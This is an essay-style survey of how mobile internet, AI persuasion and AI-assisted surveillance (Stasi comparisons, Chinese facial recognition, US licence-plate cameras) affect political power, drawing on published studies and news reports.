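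In countries that censored the internet, 3G brought more people online but did not reduce their confidence in the government. Where the internet was free but the government controlled traditional media, confidence fell by more than average. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, it rose. Guriev and colleagues conclude that people were learning how honest their governments were. Corruption scandals also raised perceptions of corruption more in regions with 3G. These included scandals from the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak about secret offshore companies.

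Across 102 parliamentary elections in Europe, the average regional expansion of mobile internet reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. If voters were only learning about bad government, they would probably have rewarded other opposition parties too. Social media may suit populist campaigns. False stories may also have played a part, but the study had no data to test that. Governing populists lost votes too, so mobile internet seems to have made it harder for any governing party to stay in power.

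People in censored countries may be afraid to tell a survey interviewer that they distrust their government, so the result there could miss a real loss of confidence. Chen and Yang (2019) tested for this in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, as part of an experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing. They asked half the students directly whether they distrusted China's central government. They asked the other half only how many statements on a list they agreed with, which hides each person's opinion but still allows an estimate of distrust across the group. The two methods put distrust at 68.9 and 69.7 percent, so these students were not hiding much, though people elsewhere might be more cautious.

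The experiment mainly tested what happens when people can get around censorship. The Great Firewall is China's system for blocking foreign websites. Anyone could buy software to bypass it for 25 dollars a month or less, but only about 3 percent of internet users regularly did. Chen and Yang randomly chose about two-thirds of the students who did not already have such software and gave them free 18-month subscriptions.

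Nearly half of those who got only the subscription never used it, and fewer than 5 percent used it to read foreign news, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*

Other students also received four months of encouragement. For the first two months, they got newsletters about blocked foreign news sites. For the next two, they could take quizzes that paid $2.50 for an answer found on the front page of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. Their time on that site rose from almost none to 5.6 minutes a week, and many kept reading after the quizzes stopped. About 23 percent of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access.

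Reading foreign news made the students more knowledgeable about censored events, less trusting of the government and more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, but no more likely to protest. They also passed on little of what they learned. If a student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, that student's roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

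Fear does not seem to have been the main obstacle, because a small payment would hardly have overcome it. Chen and Yang argue that the students had underestimated the value of news they had never seen. In their simulation, censorship remains effective even if many more students get free access, but it fails to keep the student population uninformed if all of them also get the encouragement.

Beijing students are an unusual group, and the simulation assumes that the government would not react. In practice, the government already disrupts some of the cheaper software during important political meetings. It could probably block much more, but foreign trade depends on the same tools, and the barrier does not have to be complete because most people never try to cross it.

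### Cost, control and speed

The four technologies differ in how much it costs to reach the public, where rulers can intervene, and how quickly rulers have done so.

| | What a sender needs | Where a ruler can step in | How rulers responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | A willing printer | At each print shop | Imperial ban on Luther's works in 1521, about 70 years after the first press |
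| Radio | A transmitter | At the station | Pro-Nazi broadcasts within five weeks of Hitler's appointment |
| Basic mobile phone | A phone and people to call | At the phone company | Many African governments let networks spread |
| Mobile internet | A smartphone | At the phone company, the website or the national border | Great Firewall in operation from 2003, before 3G reached China |

Making it cheaper to spread a message tends to help challengers. Luther needed only printers who expected to make money, and a European populist needed even less. But cost cannot be the whole explanation, since posting a video is also cheap in countries where 3G had no effect on confidence in the government.

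Control of the channel explains these shifts in power better than the number of people who can send messages. A government that wanted to stop a pamphlet had to find many print shops, some of them in territories it did not rule. Most internet traffic passes through a few companies and cables, so a determined state can filter it even though millions of people are sending.

Rulers also have reasons not to restrict a new technology. Manacorda and Tesei point out that phones brought economic benefits, which governments had to weigh against the risk of unrest. China makes a similar trade-off when it tolerates some software for evading censorship. How fast a ruler adapts therefore depends on what the ruler would lose by imposing control, as well as on how hard control is.

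Authorities have generally become faster at adapting to new technologies. The Church used presses for decades before Luther's supporters turned them against it. By the time 3G spread, China had been filtering the internet for years. It responded to AI even faster. Its rules for public generative AI services, which require their output to uphold "core socialist values", took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release.

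### How far AI fits the pattern

An open-weight model is in some ways like a printing press, because many people can run one outside a particular ruler's control. A chatbot run on a company's own computers is closer to a radio station, because whoever controls the company can reach all its users. A change in the chatbot's answers might also be harder to notice than the change in German radio in 1933. Listeners could hear that the news had started to praise Hitler, but someone who asks a chatbot a question has no easy way to know what it would have answered the week before.

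The Beijing experiment suggests that access to an uncensored chatbot would not by itself make people better informed about politics. Many would use it for homework and never ask about anything sensitive. Still, such a chatbot could lower one of the barriers Chen and Yang found, since a student who asks about water pollution does not need to know which foreign newspaper has covered it. A censored chatbot could give an answer that looks complete, leaving the student with no reason to look further.

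AI differs most clearly from the earlier technologies in that it can write the message. Presses, transmitters and phone networks copy or carry what people have composed. Luther wrote his pamphlets, and sympathetic preachers explained them to congregations. The Nazis needed writers and announcers for their broadcasts. A government or party that uses AI needs fewer writers who might refuse. Its opponents can save the same labor, but they may reach a smaller audience.

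AI can also write a different message for each person and respond to objections. In 1933, everyone with a radio heard the same broadcast, including people who wanted to rebut it. If a million voters each have a private conversation with an AI, an opposing party may not know what to answer. The operator also learns what each person thinks, which was not possible with a press or a radio transmitter. It can therefore use the conversations for monitoring, much as it could use facial recognition.

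This also makes the effects harder to study. Adena and colleagues could compare places with and without radio because they knew which side the broadcasts favored in each period. To study a chatbot's effects, researchers would need to know what answers different people got as well as who had access, and often only the company that runs the chatbot has records of those answers.

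## AI persuasion in politics

Researchers can measure AI persuasion without access to a company's records by paying people to talk to a chatbot and testing whether their opinions change. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) analyzed 76,977 responses from adults in the United Kingdom. Each person had a text conversation with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks.

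Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A model's effect is the difference, in points, between the people it tried to persuade and a control group. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points, while reading a 200-word message it wrote moved opinion by 6. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

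### What makes a chatbot persuasive

If only the largest models persuaded well, the few organizations that can build or rent them would have an advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore compared models of very different sizes and tried several ways of making the same model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in the model's initial training | +1.6 |
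| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | +3.5 |
| Special training for persuasion (open models) | +2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Information about the person | +0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but what developers did to a model after its initial training mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed more in persuasiveness than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

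The special training used a reward model, a second AI trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive. Training a chatbot to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no clear difference.

Among eight persuasion strategies, giving people a lot of information worked best. Two techniques that human campaigners use, appealing to the listener's moral values and asking about personal experience, did worse than telling the AI to "be as persuasive as you can".

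Giving a chatbot information about the person it was talking to made it only slightly more persuasive. Governments and large platforms hold far more personal data than anyone else, but on this evidence the data would give them little advantage in persuasion. The tests used only a person's stated views and reasons, plus nine facts such as age and political party, so years of private messages might help more.

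More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims passed the researchers' accuracy checks. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 percent were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at first, and that 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

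The false claims seem to be a byproduct of making many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it did not become more persuasive. A campaign that chose the most persuasive chatbot could therefore spread a lot of false information without meaning to.

### What a small group would need

One of the open models was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small by current standards. The reward model raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, according to the preprint of the same study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). That made Llama at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model.

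A group that runs its own model can use it to argue for positions that a supplier would refuse to promote. Because model size matters so little for persuasion, open models are less handicapped by lagging behind closed ones than they are in harder tasks.

The small model, however, relied on a reward model that was a version of GPT-4o, and on 56,283 conversations that somebody had to collect. At nine minutes each, the conversations add up to about 8,400 hours. Paying participants £12 an hour, roughly what some of the same researchers paid in a later study, would cost about £100,000. A political party, a lobbying firm or a foreign intelligence service could easily afford this, but a neighborhood association could not.

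Publishing a finished reward model, or the data to train one, would remove that barrier. The UK AI Security Institute does not let its researchers share most of their transcripts, partly because transcripts labeled with how much each person's opinion changed could help others train persuasive models.

### AI against debaters and fundraisers

A persuasive chatbot is more useful to a campaign if it can replace skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several kinds of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

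The AI's strongest opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, 4.6 fewer than the AI. The AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and randomly recruited members of the public by 8.2.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters used more facts afterward, but their results did not improve by a statistically significant amount.

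Slowing the AI down had a much larger effect. In the first contest, debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can say. The rules may have added to it, since people could not paste in prepared answers or type while they waited for a reply.

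Even the slowed-down AI would be valuable to a campaign, because it was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world and a campaign can run thousands of copies at once. Until now, candidates have had trouble holding thousands of conversations with voters if they inspired few volunteers or their volunteers quit over the message.

In the last experiment, the AI and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the firm had raised money for over seven years. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI's increase was more than three times as large, but the ratio between total donations was smaller because people in the control group gave money too.

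Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers asked participants for their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. A single conversation in January would therefore do little to help a candidate in November, but one in the last week of a campaign might help.

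### Who would gain

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate influence. The richest organizations, such as large companies, campaigns and governments, might get the best systems and use them most. Or everyone might get the same systems, and power would go to the companies that supply them, because those companies can decide which positions their models can be used to argue for.

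The researchers also see two ways AI could spread influence more widely. Cheap persuasion could help small charities and local activists compete with richer rivals. Since the AI persuades by giving information, people might also become better informed. This second benefit depends on the information being true, which participants were bad at judging. Whether they felt lied to had almost no connection with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

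Access to the leading models does not seem to be the main source of inequality so far. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on Americans. In the first experiment, a conversation with a chatbot raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, raised support by 22.4 points, and the weakest, xAI's Grok 4, by 18.8. A campaign limited to the weakest of the four would lose much less than one with no chatbot at all.

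The comparison with the video favors the chatbots because the video lasted at most a minute, while the typical conversation had seven turns. Chen and colleagues also found that telling GPT-4.1 to use facts made it less persuasive, so the best strategy in the British experiments may not suit every model.

The suppliers have leverage partly because they could refuse to help one side. In the August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbots argued the assigned side in every conversation, so the suppliers were not using this power on the two issues tested, immigration and the minimum wage. But a company could still change its policy a month before an election. If it refused to help one side, that side could switch to a competitor or an open model, but all the large suppliers might adopt similar rules.

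A supplier can also change how persuasive a model is without refusing any requests. Between the two versions of GPT-4o, persuasiveness rose while the share of accurate claims fell by 12.5 percentage points. A campaign that relied on the model would have gotten more persuasive messages but a higher risk of embarrassment over inaccurate claims, as a result of OpenAI's choice rather than its own.

### Getting voters to listen and act

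Participants in these experiments had to exchange at least two messages to get paid, but voters can ignore a campaign's messages. If a campaign texts a million people and one in a hundred stays for a full conversation that moves their opinion by 10 points, average opinion among the million moves by 0.1 points. Getting ten times as many people to listen would help the campaign more than any AI improvement that Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

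This favors whoever already has an audience. A small charity with an excellent chatbot still has to find people willing to talk to it, while many people already ask general-purpose chatbots about politics. The companies that run these chatbots already have the audience that campaigns lack, much as German radio stations already had listeners when the Nazis took control of them. These companies may gain more political influence from their chatbots' conversations with users than from their power to refuse campaigns as customers.

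Changing people's opinions may also do little to change what they do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, this raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes more did not reliably produce more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

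With so few versions to compare, the researchers could have missed a moderate link. The difference is clearer when comparing strategies. In the second experiment, giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies.

Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. An organization with many sympathizers who rarely act could therefore gain a lot from AI, whether it is a large party with a list of past donors or a popular cause that has never had the staff to call its supporters. A group with few sympathizers would gain less, even if its arguments were good.

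Opponents can also attack the AI's reputation. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about a belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest warning reduced the AI's effect by 28 percent, and participants who read it wrote more and argued back more.

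This defense is easiest for people who already have influence, such as a politician who can spread the warning to a large following. It also works against accurate information, since ChatGPT was instructed to be truthful in this experiment. But the AI kept almost three quarters of its effect among people who had just read the warning. The defense would probably be even weaker when voters do not know which model they are talking to, or do not realize that it is an AI.

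### Why a government might want a divided public

The experiments measure the effect of one conversation on one person. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models what a governing elite would do over time if it could pay to shift a whole country's opinion.

In each period of the model, the elite learns which of two policies it wants, and this can change from one period to the next. It can then pay to shift public opinion before the majority decides. Large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones. If opinion is exactly even, the elite gets its choice.

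A simple cost function shows what follows. Let getting the policy it wants be worth 1 to the elite, and let the cost of moving support from p to p′ be

k(p′ − p)²

With k at 25, a shift of 20 percentage points costs 25 × 0.2² = 1, so the elite would never pay for a larger shift just to win one decision. Suppose there are two equally weighted periods, and in each the elite is equally likely to want A or B. At the start, 65 percent of the public supports A, and the elite wants A too.

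The elite could do nothing and get A at no immediate cost. But there is an even chance that it will want B in the next period, and it would then have to lower support for A from 65 to 50 percent, at a cost of 25 × 0.15² = 0.56. The expected cost of doing nothing is half that, or 0.28.

It does better to start early. If it moves support to q now, its expected cost over both periods is

25(0.65 − q)² + ½ × 25(q − 0.5)²

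which is lowest at q = 0.6, where it comes to 0.19. The elite therefore pays to weaken support for a policy that it currently wants, because it may later want the opposite and two small shifts cost less than one large one. Over many periods, Kunievsky shows, any persuasion by a single elite moves opinion toward an even split and never away from it.

Now suppose a rival elite will govern in the second period and will always want the opposite of what the first elite wants. If support for A is still 65 percent, the rival can overturn the majority for 0.56, which is less than a win is worth, so the first elite gets nothing in the second period. At 70 percent, overturning the majority would cost 1, as much as a win is worth, so the rival leaves opinion alone and A remains the policy. The first elite has an even chance of wanting A in the second period, so keeping A is worth 0.5 to it on average.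 Moving support from 65 to 70 percent costs only 0.06, so the first elite strengthens the majority that it would have weakened without a rival.

The table gives the first elite's best choice at three levels of cost, starting from 65 or 80 percent support.

| Cost of persuasion | One elite, from 65% | One elite, from 80% | Rival governs next, from 65% | Rival governs next, from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
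| High (k = 25) | 60% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Lower (k = 6.25) | 60% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Very low (k = 3) | 60% | 70% | 65% | 80% |

When persuasion is expensive, an 80 percent majority restrains a single elite. If the elite comes to oppose the policy the public wants, lowering public support by 30 points would cost it 2.25, so it has to accept the policy. At the lower cost, it can always get its way by paying to win a majority.

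When the first elite has a rival, cheaper persuasion at first leads to a larger majority, because the first elite has to push opinion further to keep the rival from reversing it. At the lowest cost, the rival could overturn even unanimous support for only 0.75, so the first elite stops trying. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long rivalry, very cheap persuasion also leads to an even split.

The model assumes that public opinion does not drift back after the elite shifts it. In the British experiments, about 85 percent of the AI's effect was gone after ten months. If the effect fades as quickly across whole populations, a government that had created a divided public or a large majority would benefit little from it by the next year, unless it kept paying for persuasion. Also, only the governing side can persuade in each period of the model, whereas in most democracies the opposition has chatbots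 too. The model is most relevant to a country where one party controls the channels of communication and can repeat its message for years.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

The US congressional elections of November 2026 were the first in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-generated ads. Political groups spent $187 million promoting them, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections, according to an analysis by the journalism institute Poynter, reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups ran 90 percent of the ads.

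Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 AI ads by early September, before the final weeks of the campaign. Most of the ads and the spending favored Republicans. Both parties can buy AI video tools, so the difference probably comes from how willing each side was to use them rather than from unequal access.

AI can make ads much cheaper to produce, but campaigns still have to pay to show them. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that 220 ads made at least partly with AI had been found by mid-October. Spending of at least $137 million on 220 ads averages about $620,000 per ad. A local activist may now be able to make a video as polished as a national party's but still lack the money to show it to as many voters.

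*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70 percent of the AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. Many viewers may therefore not have known that the videos were made with AI.

These ads are also closer to radio broadcasts than to the chatbots in the experiments. Text messaging is more like those chatbots. American campaigns send billions of texts each election cycle, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some now use AI to hold two-way conversations with voters. The advertising totals don't show how many of those conversations took place or who paid for them.

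The totals also don't show that the ads changed any votes. Campaigns spend most where they expect a close race, so even comparing districts with many AI ads to districts with few could mislead. A campaign could measure the effect by withholding its ads from randomly chosen areas, but it would have little reason to publish the results.

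## AI monitoring of citizens

A government that cannot persuade its critics can monitor them. For most of history, this required people to overhear conversations, open letters or follow cars, and then write reports that other people had to read, so rulers who wanted to watch everyone did not have enough staff to do it.

### How many people it took to watch East Germany

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, monitored citizens more extensively than almost any other force. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) estimates that in the 1980s it had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, together 1.3 percent of the population, or about one person in 75. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports a higher estimate of 189,000 informers for 1989. At the one-in-75 ratio, China would need nearly 19 million employees and informers.

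Informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly met a Stasi officer to report on colleagues, neighbors and friends. According to Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of Stasi records, Stasi employees in postal uniforms also worked in hidden rooms at all 15 of East Germany's letter-sorting offices, where they filtered all the mail. They had this access because the postal ministry answered to the ruling party. *Schaubild Postkontrolle*, a chart from the Museum für Kommunikation Frankfurt, shows that they had twelve hours to open and check a letter, and that they made the postmark illegible if they took much longer. Machines could eventually open the envelopes, but people still had to make sense of the letters.

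The Stasi's leaders also depended on their own local offices. The rest of the East German state was highly centralized, but each Stasi district office chose its own methods. Active spies made up 0.12 percent of residents in one county and 1.03 percent in another. Historians cited by Lichter and colleagues attribute part of the variation to how zealous the local officers were.

Stasi spying did lasting damage to trust. Lichter and colleagues tested this by comparing counties on opposite sides of district borders. The districts had no lawmaking powers of their own, but their Stasi offices relied on informers to different degrees. The researchers linked these differences to surveys that followed East Germans from June 1990, including those who later moved. Simply comparing counties with many and few informers would not have proved that spying damaged trust, because the Stasi may have recruited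 more informers where people already distrusted the state.

An increase in Stasi informers of one standard deviation, a little over a third of the average, lowered people's trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations. The surveys that measured trust were from 2003 and 2008, more than a decade after the Stasi was dissolved. The same increase lowered monthly income by 84 euros and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. The published article, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), also reports a persistent loss of trust. The effect on trust is modest, but it matters for power because people who distrust strangers find it harder to organize.

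Cameras may not do the same harm, because part of the damage probably came from the Stasi's use of informers. Any friend might have been one, whereas a camera gives people no reason to suspect their neighbors. Despite its large staff, the Stasi also could not save the government it worked for, and protesters occupied its offices across the country in late 1989.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

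In August 2018, a city police department in the Chinese province of Heilongjiang ordered a facial-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found this order among nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In about 28,000 of those contracts, police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. The paper compares these purchases with 9,267 protests, demands and threats that software identified in news reports from 2014 to 2020.

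When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, security agencies there bought, on average, 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter, and they also bought more high-resolution cameras. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to it.

It is harder to tell whether the systems worked, because police buy them where there is unrest. Prefectures with a lot of AI could therefore have more unrest than others even if the AI reduces it. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem.

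1. They looked for weather that makes unrest more likely. Weather can affect how easily people gather and how easily police respond, or it can cause hardship that people protest about. It mattered mainly on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, presumably because people then already had a grievance.

2. A statistical program started from 18 measurements, such as rain, thunder and visibility, and selected the combinations that best predicted unrest. This produced a forecast for each prefecture and quarter, based on conditions that the local police could not control.

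3. The researchers checked whether favorable weather led to less extra unrest where the police had already accumulated more AI. In a prefecture with an average amount, a rise of one standard deviation in favorable weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more AI, it raised unrest by only 0.69, about a quarter less.

4. They repeated the comparison with AI that schools, hospitals and other public bodies had bought, and found no clear effect. This makes it less likely that prefectures with a lot of police AI were simply better governed or quicker to adopt new technology. Past unrest did not explain the result either.

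Facial recognition reduced unrest more when combined with high-resolution cameras. A one-standard-deviation increase in the combination cut the effect of favorable weather on unrest from 0.91 to 0.34. The cameras alone did not reduce unrest, which would make sense if the police had more footage than they could watch.

The evidence is good but not conclusive. In the simplest version of the analysis, the effect of AI alone falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, though it meets that standard once the researchers adjust for population. The weather was outside anyone's control, but the police chose where to buy AI, and they may have tightened control in other ways at the same time. The test also measures how strongly unrest responds to a trigger, not how much unrest there is. In quarters with average weather, more AI and cameras together went with more unrest, perhaps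 because police bought them where they expected trouble.

A year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the software did some of the work of patrol officers but that people still had to analyze its output. A local government can therefore watch more people with fewer willing recruits, although the software is far from replacing the police.

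The companies also gained, producing 48.6 percent more software within two years of their first security contract after a period of high unrest. That was about ten extra products, roughly half of them for commercial customers. They were also about three times as likely to start exporting as companies whose first contract in similar conditions came from another part of government, though few exported at all. A police contract gives a company revenue and large amounts of data, and the company can use both to improve what it sells to shops or foreign governments. Those governments can then buy a system that took years of Chinese police work to develop.

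Beraja and colleagues caution that China's political stability does not rest mainly on AI, and later events support them. In November 2022, after years of such purchases, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions, and the government dropped most of them the next month. The state has since extended its automated monitoring of text, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's study found that this includes work on several minority languages. Estimates from the 2010s may be too low for 2026 because the software has improved, or too high because protesters have had time to learn to cover their faces and leave their phones at home.

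### License-plate cameras in the United States

The best-documented case in the United States is the tracking of cars. Flock Safety, a private company, supplies police with roadside cameras that photograph every passing vehicle, and software records its license plate, color, make and model along with the time and place. In November 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, described how the company combines these records in one searchable database and encourages police departments to share theirs with others across the country.

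Sharing lets a town that has paid for ten cameras search tens of thousands. But the town also loses control over its own records, because an officer a thousand miles away can search them for reasons its residents would reject. In May 2025, authorities in Texas searched 83,000 cameras, including some in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). The county sheriff said that her family feared she would bleed to death and that officers wanted to get her to a hospital.

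EFF obtained records of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. In most cases, officers needed no warrant and only had to type a few words as a reason. More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches connected with protests, including several related to No Kings, a series of large marches against the Trump administration. The table lists some examples from 2025 and counts each agency's cameras as one network.

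| Police agency | Reason typed in | Networks searched |
|---|---|---|
| Lubbock, Texas | "protest veh." | 5,966 |
| Beaumont, Texas | "KINGS DAY PROTEST" | 1,774 |
| Homewood, Alabama | "PROTEST CASE" and "PROTEST INV." | 1,308 |
| San Bernardino County, California | "no king" | 711 |
| Tempe, Arizona | "ATL No Kings Protest" | 425 |

According to EFF, police in Tempe were trying to locate any red vehicle on the road within a certain period. They do not seem to have had a particular plate in mind. This kind of search depends on image recognition, because otherwise someone would have to look through the photographs from all 425 networks.

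Some searches focused on particular critics. Three agencies ran dozens of searches for members of Direct Action Everywhere, an animal-rights group that uses civil disobedience against factory farms. The US Border Patrol ran seven searches for a driver who had raised a middle finger at vehicles carrying detainees. The driver had also allegedly pulled in front of one of the vehicles and slowed down, forcing it to brake hard, and prosecutors later brought charges. It is hard to tell whether the Border Patrol ran the searches because of the gesture or because of the alleged dangerous driving. A warrant requirement would have made it explain its reasons to a judge.

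Fewer than one in 10,000 searches were related to protests. Some of these may have concerned real crimes, and a few were meant to protect protesters. In Wichita, Kansas, an officer ran 22 searches after a tip that someone planned to harm people at protests. But the true number of protest searches is probably higher, because about a fifth of all the searches EFF reviewed were logged with only a vague reason such as "investigation".

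Even rare searches of trip records can discourage people from protesting, because a driver on the way to a march cannot know whether anyone will look up the trip later. EFF advises protesters to consider walking, cycling, sharing a car or parking farther away. These options are easy in a dense city but much harder for someone who lives forty miles away.

### More power for individual officers

The cameras also change who holds power within the police. Following someone for a month used to take a team, so a supervisor had to agree to it. An officer can now do something similar alone, in a few minutes, and for private reasons. In Krištopaitytė (2026), *Officers accused of turning Flock network into a women-stalking tool*, police and court records show at least 50 American officers facing accusations or charges of using plate readers to track women they knew. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian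 law firm, has catalogued more than 100 cases of abuse, including stalking and wrongful stops, according to Ingraham (2026), in *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse*. (ALPR stands for automated license-plate reader.)

These are only the cases that came to light, and they involve a small share of the officers with access. They still show that the technology can give the police as a whole more power over residents while spreading that power among thousands of individual officers whom their chiefs may find hard to supervise.

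The supplier also gains leverage because it can decide which agencies have accounts. Flock gave the Border Patrol access during a trial in the first half of 2025 and says it has since paused that access. Federal immigration agencies still reached the data through local police, who ran searches for them or lent them logins. Flock could not fully control who used the data once thousands of police departments had access.

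### The case for the cameras

Police want plate readers because many offenders use cars and cars cross town lines. If someone steals a car in one county and abandons it in another, police in either county may be unable to trace it using only their own cameras. Pooling the records solves this problem and can also help in urgent cases, such as finding a missing person or a driver who has threatened to hit protesters. In the Alabama case described below, police used the database to trace a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex.

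Examples like these show that the network can help find a particular car, but not whether it reduces crime. Cities may buy cameras because crime is rising, just as Chinese police bought facial recognition after unrest, so comparing cities with and without cameras could hide a real benefit. If crime was already falling across the country, comparing a city before and after it installed cameras could make them look effective when they weren't. Even 12 million searches are weak evidence of effectiveness unless someone records how many led to an arrest that police would not otherwise have made.

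A city could test whether cameras reduce crime or help solve cases by installing them in stages, in randomly ordered neighborhoods, and comparing reported crime and solved cases between neighborhoods with and without them. It could also test how much of the benefit depends on storing records of everyone's movements. A camera that only checks passing plates against a list of stolen cars needs to store almost nothing about other drivers. Investigating a crime discovered a week later does require stored records, but it may not require searching across 5,966 networks.

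### How courts and cities have responded

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches. Sanders reports that two federal judges reached opposite conclusions in late 2026 about whether searching Flock's database without a warrant violates it.

In October, Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma threw out evidence from a deputy's search. The deputy had looked up a car for no apparent reason except its California plate, and received a month of location data with more than 50 sightings in several states. Hill called the technology "indiscriminate mass surveillance".

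In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama refused to exclude similar evidence. He relied on an earlier ruling that drivers on public roads cannot expect their movements to be private. In this view, each photograph only shows a car that anyone on the street could have seen, and a court has to judge the system as it is, not as it may become.

The two judges disagree mainly about whether to consider each photograph separately or the whole record together. One officer at a roadside can see a car pass, but matching what the Oklahoma deputy got from a single search would take officers at dozens of places recording every car. The idea that drivers have no privacy on public roads did less harm when following people took so much work that most drivers were protected anyway. If courts apply that idea unchanged to the database, residents will lose this protection without a vote.

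Neither decision binds courts elsewhere. Flock says that most courts have agreed with its position and that it expects a higher court to overturn Hill's decision.

Cities can act sooner than appeals courts because they decide whether to keep their cameras. In June 2026, the *flock* page of Techdirt, a blog that is very critical of Flock, reported that some cities were covering their cameras with garbage bags. DeFlock The USA's *When a Flock Ban Stalls* (2026) reports that a local attempt at a ban has stalled elsewhere. DeFlock The USA campaigns against the cameras and lists places that have canceled their contracts.

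Leaving the network only partly protects a city's residents. The network stops recording their cars in the city but still records them in the next town. The city's police also lose a tool that the neighboring force keeps. This may make it hard for one city to leave on its own, and it gives state legislatures and courts more influence over the outcome than any single city council has.

### What language models add

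Face and license plate recognition mostly show police where someone was. The Stasi's informers and letter readers also tried to find out what people thought and planned, which requires understanding language. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can do some of this work on text, and on speech and video once other software has converted them to text.

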